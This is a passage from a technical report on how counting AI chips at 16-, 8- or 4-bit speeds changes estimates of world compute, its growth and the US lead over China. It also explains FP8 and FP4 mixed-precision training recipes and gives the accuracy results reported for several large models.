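| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.9 |
| Operations per second | | 1.8 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^22 |

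The 16-bit and 8-bit totals differ by about 47,000 H100e, or 0.3%, mostly because of TPU v4. In raw operations per second, however, the 8-bit total is twice the 16-bit total. Measured by TPP, the stock rises to about 19.3 million H100e, and nearly all of the increase comes from 940,000 GB300-class chips.

Counting Blackwell at FP4 adds 8.8 million H100e and raises the total by 49%, although Blackwell chips are only an eighth of the stock by number. AMD's MI350 series also supports FP4, but counting it at FP4 too would add just 0.1 million. The mixed count is most accurate if owners run all their Blackwell chips in FP4 all the time and all other chips in 8 bits.

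These differences can be compared with the uncertainty in the number of chips. Epoch AI checked its revenue-based model against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so his figure corresponds to 3 million packages. The model's estimates are 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell packages. Using Huang's numbers would raise the world total by about 5%, from 18.1 to 18.9 million H100e.

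The model may also slightly overstate the speed of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI gives every Blackwell chip the speed of those in GB200 and GB300 systems, which it rates 10% faster than standalone B200s and B300s. If every Blackwell chip were standalone, which is certainly not the case, the world total would fall by about 0.6 million H100e.

IFP's separate estimate for the end of 2025 assumes more Blackwell chips (3.1 million) and a lower average speed for each (4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second). Its total for Hopper and Blackwell together is 21.4 × 10^21 FP8 operations per second, or 10.8 million H100e. The matching groups in Epoch AI's table total 11.1 million H100e two months earlier. The totals are close, even though the Blackwell chip counts differ by more than a fifth. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds makes less difference than any of these uncertainties, while the choice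 to count FP4 makes several times more.

Crediting newer chips with a faster format than older ones also inflates estimates of growth. From the end of 2024 to the last entries in the January table, the stock rose from 6.9 to 18.1 million H100e at 8 bits, a factor of 2.6. With Blackwell counted at FP4, it rose from 7.4 to 26.9 million, a factor of 3.6.

### The stock in autumn 2026

Extending the January table's sales by two months, to the end of 2025, gives a stock of about 21 million H100e, roughly three times the 6.9 million a year earlier.

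Epoch AI's estimates of growth came down during 2026. Epoch AI had fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards and estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), a doubling time of seven months. In October 2026 it separated the recent period from the surge that followed ChatGPT, and found that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

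These rates imply a world stock of roughly 45 million H100e at the end of September 2026. The January table puts the stock a year earlier at 16.5 million, including 3.9 million added in the preceding three months. If additions then grew by 26% a quarter (2.5-fold a year), the next four quarters added 4.9, 6.2, 7.7 and 9.7 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity at 8 bits had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If this refers to the whole stock over the same twelve months, the total is similar, at 43 million.

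Google's TPUs are a check on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies most of them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e. The January table lists 0.8 million H100e of TPUs for the same quarter of 2025. The H100e total grew 2.5-fold with only slightly more chips, because the average TPU went from about 1 H100e to 2.5.

Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the first $20 billion, for the quarter to late October. This was nearly a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced. At $80,000 per GPU, which is only a plausible guess and nearly twice what Epoch AI assumes for a B300, $20 billion would mean 250,000 chips. They would add 1.0 million H100e by BF16, 2.2 million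 by FP8, and 4.4 million if Rubin's FP4 performance were compared with the H100's FP8 performance.

The recount for autumn 2026 is therefore an extrapolation. It uses 44 million H100e at 8 bits, the midpoint of the two routes. It also assumes that Nvidia supplied 60% of the compute added since September 2025 and that most of the Blackwell chips added in that period were GB300s. Both shares continue the pattern of late 2025.

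| Method | Stock in late 2025 (million H100e) | Stock in autumn 2026 (million H100e) | Operations per second in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 16 bits | 18.1 | about 43 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| All at 8 bits | 18.1 | about 44 | 8.7 × 10^22 |
| Blackwell and Rubin at FP4 | 26.9 | about 80 | 16 × 10^22 |

The 16-bit and 8-bit counts have diverged, but only by about 3%. The gap could be somewhat wider, since the estimate assumes that every new chip other than Rubin doubles its speed from 16 to 8 bits. The FP4 count has moved much further from both. It rose from 1.5 times the 8-bit count in late 2025 to about 1.8 times a year later, mainly because GB300, which has extra FP4 capacity, displaced GB200.

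As Rubin's share rises, the growth rate will start to depend on the format. A factory that replaced its output of GB300s with the same number of Rubin packages would increase the compute it shipped 3.5-fold by FP8 and 1.6-fold by BF16. Epoch AI's method uses the 8-bit figure, so its future estimates of growth will include the larger jump. That is fair if developers train in FP8. For those who stay in BF16, each Rubin chip will provide less than half the H100e it is counted as.

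These counts measure only arithmetic, but the speed of serving models to users is often limited by memory or by communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 index that accounts for both. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e can therefore understate growth for some kinds of inference, even where an FP4 count would overstate it for training.

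### How the format changes the US lead over China

Counting Blackwell chips at FP4 instead of FP8 more than doubles one export-policy estimate of the US lead over China in AI compute. In December 2025, IFP estimated that lead for chips produced in 2026, assuming no exports of advanced chips to China and no smuggling. The lead was 21-fold at FP8 and 49-fold at FP4. IFP's earlier work, which used TPP, had put it at 31-fold.

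The range is wide because using FP4 raises the US total but not China's. IFP measured compute in units of one B300 running in FP8. If companies can make full use of FP4, each B300 counts as three units, while the Huawei chips in the estimate gain nothing because they have no 4-bit arithmetic. Suppose the United States produces 21 units for every unit China produces, with 14 coming from B300s and 7 from chips that don't benefit from FP4. Counting each B300 as three units raises the US total to 14 × 3 + 7 = 49, IFP's upper figure. Counting each as 1.5 units, as TPP does relative to FP8, gives 28, fairly close to the earlier 31.

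The decision at issue was whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed. IFP calculated that unlimited sales would shrink the US lead to between 1.3-fold and 4.0-fold by FP8, depending mainly on Chinese demand. The lead would be between 2.1-fold and 6.7-fold by FP4, because the H200, like the H100, cannot calculate in FP4. If Chinese demand were high, the choice of format would therefore determine whether an official expected near parity or a US lead of more than twofold. IFP also found that a dollar spent on H200s bought 70% as much FP8 performance as a dollar spent on B300s. That same dollar of H200s buys less than a quarter as much performance if the B300 is measured in FP4.

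IFP expected the real lead to fall between its figures. It mostly used FP8 in its comparisons because the experts it consulted knew of no company yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train models. The lower figures were therefore the better guide to training at the time. The 49-fold figure also depends on China's own chips gaining nothing from FP4. If FP4 doubled the speed of all those chips, the lead would be about 25-fold, not far above the FP8 estimate. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports.

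## Training in FP8: method, accuracy and adoption

Counting chips by their 8-bit speed makes sense for training only if developers train in 8 bits and get models about as good as those trained in 16 bits. A few years ago, it wasn't obvious that either condition would hold. Rounding to the E4M3 version of FP8 can change a number by about 6%, and a training run repeats such roundings over trillions of tokens. Developers made FP8 work by using it for the largest matrix multiplications and keeping more bits almost everywhere else, which is called mixed-precision training.

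### One layer through a training step

Most of the arithmetic in a language model takes place in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of activations X (one row per token) by a matrix of weights W. Training such a layer takes three multiplications:

Y = X × W (forward pass, the layer's output)

dX = dY × Wᵀ (backward pass, the gradient for the layer's input)

dW = Xᵀ × dY (backward pass, the gradient for the weights)

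Here dY is the gradient that arrives from the next layer, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each multiplication takes two operations per weight per token, so the three together take six. Using FP8 only in the forward pass would therefore speed up just a third of this work.

In a full FP8 step, all three multiplications follow the same pattern:

1. The software divides X and W into groups and finds the largest value in each. It chooses a scale factor that brings this value to 448, the top of the E4M3 range. If the largest activation in a group is 8.96, the scale factor is 0.02.
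2. It divides each number by the scale factor and rounds to the nearest FP8 value. An activation of 1.37 becomes 68.5, which rounds to 72 and so represents 1.44.
3. The tensor cores multiply the FP8 numbers and add up the products in a wider format. The chip applies the scale factors to the sums and writes the output in 16 or 32 bits.
4. In the backward pass, the software scales and rounds dY in the same way. The chip multiplies it by the weights to get dX and by the saved activations to get dW.
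5. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, uses dW to update a master copy of the weights in FP32. The software then rounds this copy to FP8 for the next step.

The master copy is necessary because a single update is usually much smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values. Suppose a weight is 1, its scale factor is 1 and each update adds 0.0001. The next FP8 value is 1.125, so if updates were added directly to the FP8 weight, it would round back to 1 every time. The same would happen in BF16, where the next value is 1.0078. In FP32 the updates accumulate, and after a little over 600 of them the FP8 copy moves to 1.125.

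Many systems also keep a BF16 copy between the FP32 and FP8 ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, explains how to skip it by rounding straight from FP32 to FP8. FP8 can still save less memory than its bit count suggests. Scale groups must run along the direction in which the chip sums the products, and this direction changes between the forward and backward passes. With MXFP8, the 8-bit format of the MX standard, the software therefore stores two FP8 versions of a tensor, which together take about as much space as one in BF16.

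### What stays in 16 or 32 bits

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists the parts of the model that stayed in BF16 or FP32, including the embedding layer (which turns tokens into lists of numbers), the output layer, the normalisation steps and the attention operation. The router also stayed in higher precision. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Nvidia's Megatron Core software keeps routers in FP32 because rounding errors in their scores could destabilise the choice of experts.

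Most of these parts do little arithmetic, so keeping them in higher precision slows training only slightly. Attention is the exception, because the work of scoring and combining tokens, its core, grows with the square of the text's length. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts this core at 10–15% of training FLOP for short sequences and 69% for sequences of 64,000 tokens. If the core stays in BF16, FP8 can speed up at most 85–90% of the arithmetic in ordinary pretraining, but only about 31% in training on 64,000-token sequences.

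DeepSeek-V3's own figures fit the lower range. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and six operations per parameter make 222 billion operations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, which leaves about 11% of the total for attention and other work.

Developers keep attention out of FP8 because errors in it can build up unnoticed. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such failure. Adding the same constant to all of a token's attention scores leaves the resulting weights unchanged, so the gradients of those scores must sum to zero. Standard attention software enforces this with a correction calculated from the forward pass's output. In FP8, the forward and backward passes use differently rounded versions of the same numbers, so the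 correction no longer matches and a small error enters each update.

FP8 attention did more damage in larger models. It raised the loss (the prediction error) only modestly in a model with 569 million parameters. Models with 1.67 and 5.29 billion parameters at first did as well as their 16-bit counterparts, then did worse. The 1.67-billion-parameter model ended with a validation loss of 1.90, compared with 1.42 for 16-bit attention and 1.61 for Nvidia's own FP8 attention software. When Tang and colleagues recalculated the correction from matching numbers, the loss fell to 1.42, the same as with 16-bit attention. This suggests that attention could move to FP8 too, though they tested it on no more than 30 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny fraction of a frontier run.

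### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 250 billion operations per token, this comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Zhao and colleagues, it was the first large open-source model trained in FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues had tested FP8 in 2022 on a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability, argues that earlier FP8 methods were not yet economically viable. It cites DeepSeek's decision to write its own low-level software, which would have been unnecessary if existing methods had been stable enough. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the lack of earlier public examples.

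DeepSeek changed how the scale factors work and how the chip adds up products. Earlier methods gave a whole tensor, or at best each row, a single scale factor, so one unusually large activation could push many others towards zero. DeepSeek gives each "tile" of 128 consecutive activations from a token its own scale, so an outlier can distort at most the 127 other values in its tile. Weights, which vary less, share a scale in blocks of 128 × 128. The narrower spread within each group also let DeepSeek use E4M3 for gradients, where others had used E5M2 for its wider range.

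The shape of the groups affects training stability. When DeepSeek scaled activation gradients in 128 × 128 blocks as well, training broke down (diverged) for a test model with 16 billion parameters.

The change to the sums makes up for a weakness in Nvidia's Hopper chips. Their tensor cores keep only about 13 or 14 fraction bits in the running total of an FP8 multiplication, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), while FP32 has 23. With 13 fraction bits, a running total of 600 can change only in steps of 0.0625, so smaller products are lost. DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2% in sums of 4,096 products. Its software therefore moves the partial sum after every 128 products from the tensor cores to the chip's general-purpose circuits, which multiply it by the scale factors and add it to a total in FP32. A tile is also 128 values wide, so each partial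 sum needs only one pair of scale factors.

Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for more precise addition and built-in support for fine-grained scaling. Blackwell's tensor cores apply the scales of MX formats themselves. They also seem to add more precisely, since measurements found 25 fraction bits for FP8 multiplications without block scales. It is unclear whether this is also true of the block-scaled instruction that MXFP8 uses, as *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* reports no known measurement of it.

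To measure how FP8 affects training loss, DeepSeek trained two models smaller than DeepSeek-V3 in both FP8 and BF16. One had 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion parameters and was trained on about 0.9 trillion. In both cases the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. The widely quoted 0.25% comes from these smaller models, because DeepSeek did not train DeepSeek-V3 itself in both formats. The larger of the two had a third of DeepSeek-V3's parameters and used 6% as many training tokens.

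### Accuracy in longer and larger runs

Later work answered some of the questions DeepSeek's tests left open. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 received. Perplexity stayed within 0.50% of the BF16 run throughout, and scores on reasoning and knowledge tests matched. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so at a loss of 2, a 0.25% increase in loss raises perplexity by about 0.5%. The 0.50% limit is therefore about as strict as DeepSeek's.

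The experiment ran on Hopper chips, which have no MXFP8 circuits, so the software rounded each input to MXFP8 and converted it back to BF16 before multiplying. This tests the effect of rounding the inputs, which is the main concern, but not how Blackwell adds up the products.

The result also depended on how the software rounded the scale factors, which MXFP8 restricts to powers of two. If the largest value in a block is 500, the ideal factor is 500 / 448, or about 1.12. Rounding down gives a factor of 1, and 500 is cut off at 448, an error of 10%. Rounding up gives a factor of 2, and 500 becomes 250, which rounds to 256 and represents 512, an error of 2.4%. The method suggested in the industry standard in effect rounds down. Mishra and colleagues found that this harmed training and that rounding up fixed the problem.

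At the trillion-parameter scale, the best evidence comes from Ling-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with 51 billion parameters active per token. Tang and colleagues cite a loss within 0.25% of BF16's after 900 billion tokens. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the developers' report on the Ling 2.0 family, calls Ling-1T the largest open-source model "trained entirely in FP8 precision". Tang and colleagues say the FP8 multiplications cover most of the linear layers but not the attention core, so "entirely" seems to describe the length of the run more than the arithmetic.

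FP8 has also failed in a large run. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open family of Swiss models, describes a switch to FP8, with one scale factor per tensor, after about 8 trillion tokens of 16-bit training. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01, held steady for 300 billion tokens, and then climbed much further. The team undid the switch and did not use FP8 in the main run. In later work, it made FP8 training more stable by changing where the model normalises its activations, which reduced outliers.

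Coarse scaling may have contributed to the failure but does not fully explain it. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model whose developers also used one scale per tensor, with E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass. A model's design and outliers also seem to matter.

Tests on small models or short runs can make an FP8 method look safer than it is. The FP8 run of Apertus looked sound for 300 billion tokens, more than many published experiments use. Mishra and colleagues found that E5M2 gradients did no harm in a model with 843 million parameters but clearly worsened one with 8 billion. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the loss gap passed 0.01 only after about 19,000 updates. A loss gap of at most about 0.25% is therefore a good estimate for methods with fine-grained scaling and 16-bit attention, but not for FP8 training in general.

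### How quickly developers adopt new formats

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) estimated when FP8 would become the norm from earlier transitions between formats. Epoch AI started with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A program searched their technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision", and GPT-4.1, a language model, assigned a format based on the surrounding text. This identified a format for 272 models, about a third of the total. Epoch AI labelled 194 cases by hand to compare, and the automated method got 8 of them wrong. A larger dataset, with a known format for 570 models, showed very similar trends.

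FP16 and BF16 spread at about the same pace. Each gained some early users in its first two years, was used in half of the models by around the third year, and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was near the end of this process and FP8 was at the start. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it would be standard by about 2028.

Epoch AI counts chips by their 8-bit speed because it understands that major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats. That describes major labs, while the adoption study gives every model equal weight, whether it took a university a week to train or a major lab several months. This difference may explain why the projection puts the change years later. Epoch AI found that early adopters of a format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile in training compute for their year. A new format can therefore account for most of the world's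 training compute while most models still use the old one.

The study may also have missed some early use of FP8, because Epoch AI could not find the format of many recent high-profile models, which are the most likely to have adopted FP8 early. The statement about major labs is the more relevant of the two for estimates of usable compute, because these labs run the largest training jobs. It is also the weaker evidence, because Epoch AI does not list the models it is based on.

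### Which large models used FP8

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 partly support Epoch AI's view. Meta says it used FP8 on 32,000 GPUs to pretrain Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family. Nvidia used FP8 for its Nemotron-H models and has since moved to 4-bit training with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The table lists the large models for which there is public evidence of FP8 in pretraining, along with Apertus.

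| Model | Format of the main multiplications | Scaling or exceptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | tiles and blocks of 128 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | FP8 | some Llama 4 layers in higher precision | Meta; Mishra and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H | FP8 | one scale per tensor, some layers in higher precision | Mishra and colleagues |
| Ling 2.0, including Ling-1T | FP8 | tiles and blocks of 128 | *Every Activation Boosted*; *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
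| MiniMax-M2 | FP8 | tiles and blocks of 128 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| A.X K1 | FP8 | one scale per tensor | *A.X K1 Technical Report* |
| Apertus | 16-bit | abandoned FP8 after a trial | *Apertus* |

Most of the entries are based on the developer's own account, but the one for MiniMax-M2 comes second-hand from Nvidia's list of models that used this kind of scaling. The entries overrepresent developers who publish their methods, many of them Chinese, and Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in showing that its faster formats work. They show that FP8 pretraining is practical at the largest publicly documented scales, but not what share of all training uses it.

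The format in which a developer releases a model does not establish the precision it was trained in. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters whose original checkpoint (the saved weights) is in BF16, along with FP8 versions that the developers later made from it because they are cheaper to run. A BF16 release does not prove 16-bit training either, because a developer can multiply in FP8 during training and still save the weights in BF16.

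Most closed developers do not disclose the format they train in, and published weights do not always reveal it. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025, but *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports finding no public documentation of the model's training setup, only rumours that OpenAI trained it in 4 bits. Outsiders have to infer the format from the chips these developers own and from what more open competitors do. A wrong guess between BF16 and FP8 misstates peak throughput by a factor of two on most chips and by more than four on Rubin.

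## Training in FP4: method, accuracy and adoption

FP4 is faster than FP8 but rounds numbers much more coarsely. Until recently it was useful only for storing numbers, according to *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a post from Nvidia's research group. Nvidia has since pretrained two large models mostly in FP4, and at least one other developer uses it for part of its training. Training in FP4 usually gives a loss 0.5% to 1.5% higher than training in higher precision, several times the 0.25% gap that DeepSeek measured for FP8.

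### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats and run both at the same speed. In MXFP4, which comes from the MX industry standard, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale stored in FP8 (E4M3), and the whole tensor has one more scale in FP32. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

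For example, a block might include the weights 0.05, −0.10, 0.14 and 0.20, where 0.20 is the largest value in the block and 2.1 is the largest in the whole tensor. The ideal scale would map 0.20 to 6, the largest FP4 value, so it is 0.20 / 6 ≈ 0.0333.

MXFP4 has no scale between 1/32 (0.03125) and 1/16 (0.0625), so Nvidia rounds up to 1/16, as in MXFP8 training. Dividing the weights by 0.0625 gives 0.8, −1.6, 2.24 and 3.2, which round to the FP4 values 1, −1.5, 2 and 3.

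NVFP4 takes two steps, which *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* sets out:

1. The software calculates a factor for the tensor, 6 × 448 / 2.1 = 1,280. With this factor, the block that contains 2.1 gets a scale of exactly 448, the largest E4M3 value.
2. It multiplies the block's ideal scale by this factor, which gives 42.7, and rounds to the nearest E4M3 value, 44. The scale that the block really uses is 44 / 1,280 = 0.0344.

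Dividing the weights by 0.0344 gives about 1.45, −2.91, 4.07 and 5.82, which round to 1.5, −3, 4 and 6. Multiplying back by each format's scale gives the values that the model actually computes with:

| Original weight | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 0.0625 | −0.094 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 25% |
| NVFP4 | 0.052 | −0.103 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 3% |

The example is close to the worst case for MXFP4. The largest weight scales to just above 3, so the FP4 values 4 and 6 go unused. If the largest weight were 0.36, the ideal scale would be 0.06, and MXFP4's 0.0625 would fit about as well as NVFP4's scale.

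NVFP4's smaller blocks also help, because an outlier can distort only 15 other numbers instead of 31. Its finer block scales make a tensor-wide scale necessary, because E4M3 covers a far narrower range than powers of two do. Without the tensor-wide scale, the scales of many blocks could fall outside that range.

Nvidia compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. The loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 for NVFP4 and 2.5% higher for MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model.

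### Nvidia's recipe and the failures it prevents

Even though NVFP4 is a better format, training diverged early when Nvidia rounded every linear layer of its test models to it and took no other precautions. Nvidia's 2025 recipe adds four precautions.

Nvidia keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. The last layers had the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients, and seem to need more range and precision than FP4 offers. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training was stable with either the last four blocks of layers or the first two and last two in BF16, but not with only the first four. Attention and the other parts that stay in 16 or 32 bits in FP8 training also stay in 16 or 32 bits here.

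Random Hadamard transforms deal with outliers. A Hadamard matrix H contains only +1s and −1s, apart from a constant factor, and multiplying by it replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of the whole group. If an activation takes the values 30, 1, −1 and 2 for four tokens, the scale is 5, and FP4 rounds the 1 and the −1 to zero. After a four-by-four transform the values are 16, 13, 15 and 16, and none of them rounds to zero. The transform cancels out in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, because HᵀH is the identity matrix:

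(HX)ᵀ × (H dY) = Xᵀ × HᵀH × dY = Xᵀ × dY = dW

Nvidia's transform mixes 16 values at a time and flips some signs at random to break up regular patterns of outliers. Nvidia uses it only for weight gradients. In the other two multiplications of a training step, it made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, probably because it added more rounding error than it removed.

Nvidia's third precaution is to give each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale, so that each weight rounds the same way in the forward and backward passes. The chip reads weights along rows in the forward pass and along columns in the backward pass. With ordinary blocks of 16, a weight belongs to a different block each time and can round to two different values. For example, a weight of 0.05 stays nonzero in a row whose largest value is 0.20, but becomes zero in a column whose largest value is 2.1. The backward pass then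 calculates gradients for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. The squares are coarser than rows of 16, but in Nvidia's tests the benefit of consistency outweighed the loss of precision.

Gradients need a different kind of rounding. If a gradient is 0.1 after scaling, rounding to the nearest FP4 value gives zero every time, and the model learns nothing from it. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into zero otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Each result is less accurate, but the errors average out over many tokens. This works only for gradients; when Nvidia rounded weights or activations stochastically, the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged.

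Nvidia then checked the recipe on a model with 12 billion parameters. Starting from a checkpoint at 3.4 trillion tokens, it removed one precaution at a time, and each removal made the loss worse. Some of these effects did not appear in the smaller model. Random sign flips, for example, made no difference with 1.2 billion parameters but helped with 12 billion.

### A 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens

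The largest run in the 2025 study trained this 12-billion-parameter hybrid model on 10 trillion tokens. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less computation on long texts. For comparison, Nvidia also trained the model in FP8, with scaling much like DeepSeek's. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate (the size of each update). FP8 loss is itself slightly higher than BF16 loss, so NVFP4's gap to BF16 was probably a little larger.

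The benchmark scores, in percent, show no consistent loss:

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
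| MBPP+ (code) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Code is the only area where NVFP4 scored lower on both tests, and Nvidia suspects noise. Later evidence makes this plausible. When Nvidia researchers and colleagues repeated an NVFP4 run three times with smaller token budgets, the average code score varied by 6–7% in one model and 5–6% in another, compared with a gap of about 5% in the table. But noise of this size could also hide a real drop of a few percent. Validation loss is the more sensitive measure, and it is worse with 4-bit training.

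Switching to higher precision late in training can close most of the gap in loss between FP4 and FP8. When Nvidia switched the model to BF16 for the last 18% of the run, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with 6% of the run's total computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass brought no such improvement, though an earlier study by other researchers had found one.

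### Which precautions hold up in longer runs

By 2026 researchers had proposed several rival recipes but had tested most of them only on small models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat compared the main ideas under the same conditions. They trained two of Nvidia's designs on up to a trillion tokens each: a dense model, which uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion for each.

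Their best recipe, Mosaic, changes three of Nvidia's four precautions:

- It drops the 16 × 16 squares and gives weights ordinary blocks of 16. For the backward pass it rounds the already rounded weights again, which keeps the two versions close.
- It applies random Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications, in groups of 128 and with new random signs throughout training.
- It replaces stochastic rounding with a method called MS-EDEN, which rotates the gradients at random and then corrects each block's scale. The errors still average out, but each one is smaller.

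Mosaic also tries two scales for each block of weights or activations and uses the one that suits the block better, an idea known as Four Over Six. The first scale maps the block's largest value to 6. The next FP4 value down is 4, so FP4 can't exactly represent anything between two-thirds of the maximum and the maximum. The second scale maps the largest value to 4, which lets 3 represent three-quarters of the maximum.

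| Model | Loss gap to BF16 with Mosaic | Improvement on Nvidia's 2025 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, dense | under 1.2% | 0.24 points |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | under 0.81% | 0.36 points |

The improvements are several times larger than the differences between repeated runs, which were at most about 0.06% of the loss. But the improvements hardly show up in benchmarks. Agrusa and colleagues list twelve comparisons between the two recipes, and only two exceed the noise, both in Mosaic's favour.

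Keeping some layers in BF16, the one precaution that Mosaic leaves unchanged, turned out to be essential. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, even though Mosaic reduces rounding errors in other ways. A close variant had worked without any BF16 layers on small models and short runs. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the choice of rounding method for the backward pass made no clear difference to the 30-billion-parameter model.

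The ranking of recipes also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. As with FP8, short experiments can therefore mislead, although they do reveal a recipe that fails badly.

Some encouraging results for MXFP4 come from a short run. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the chip maker AMD on the architecture of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The final loss was 3.3350 in MXFP4 and 3.3283 in BF16, a gap of 0.2%. But the run covered only about 2.1 billion tokens (16,128 steps of 16 sequences, each 8,192 tokens long), about a seventieth of the 150 billion it took for the NVFP4 rankings to settle.

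AMD's tests are more useful on a failure called weight oscillation. Suppose a master weight, after scaling, moves back and forth between 2.49 and 2.51. The first rounds to 2 and the second to 3, so a change of 0.02 becomes a jump of 1 in the weight used for multiplication. Every 200 steps, AMD's software compares how far each weight has moved in rounded and unrounded form. If the rounded form has moved more than four times as far, the software sets the master weight to its current rounded value, which is well inside the range that rounds to it. This halved the remaining loss gap. Three other techniques made individual multiplications more accurate but did not improve the full training run.

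### Models pretrained in FP4

In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced that Nvidia would train the two larger models in a new open family in NVFP4. At the time, IFP's experts knew of no company that used Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia used the chips' 4-bit circuits for all three multiplications in a training step, whereas the earlier 12-billion-parameter study had only simulated the format by rounding numbers to NVFP4 and then multiplying them in BF16.

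Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and Nvidia pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens. The recipe follows the 2025 one but keeps more layers out of NVFP4. The last 15% of the network and the layers that feed the attention operation stay in BF16, the latter because the model has few of them. The output layers of the Mamba blocks use MXFP8, because NVFP4 had turned as many as 40% of their values into zeros in a smaller model.

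*Nemotron 3 Super* reports that 7% of the model's parameters had weight gradients of exactly zero by the end of the run. In an experiment with the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens. Many of these gradients were tiny in BF16 too, so the model may not have lost much. Nvidia also tried switching Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens. This improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so Nvidia kept NVFP4 to the end.

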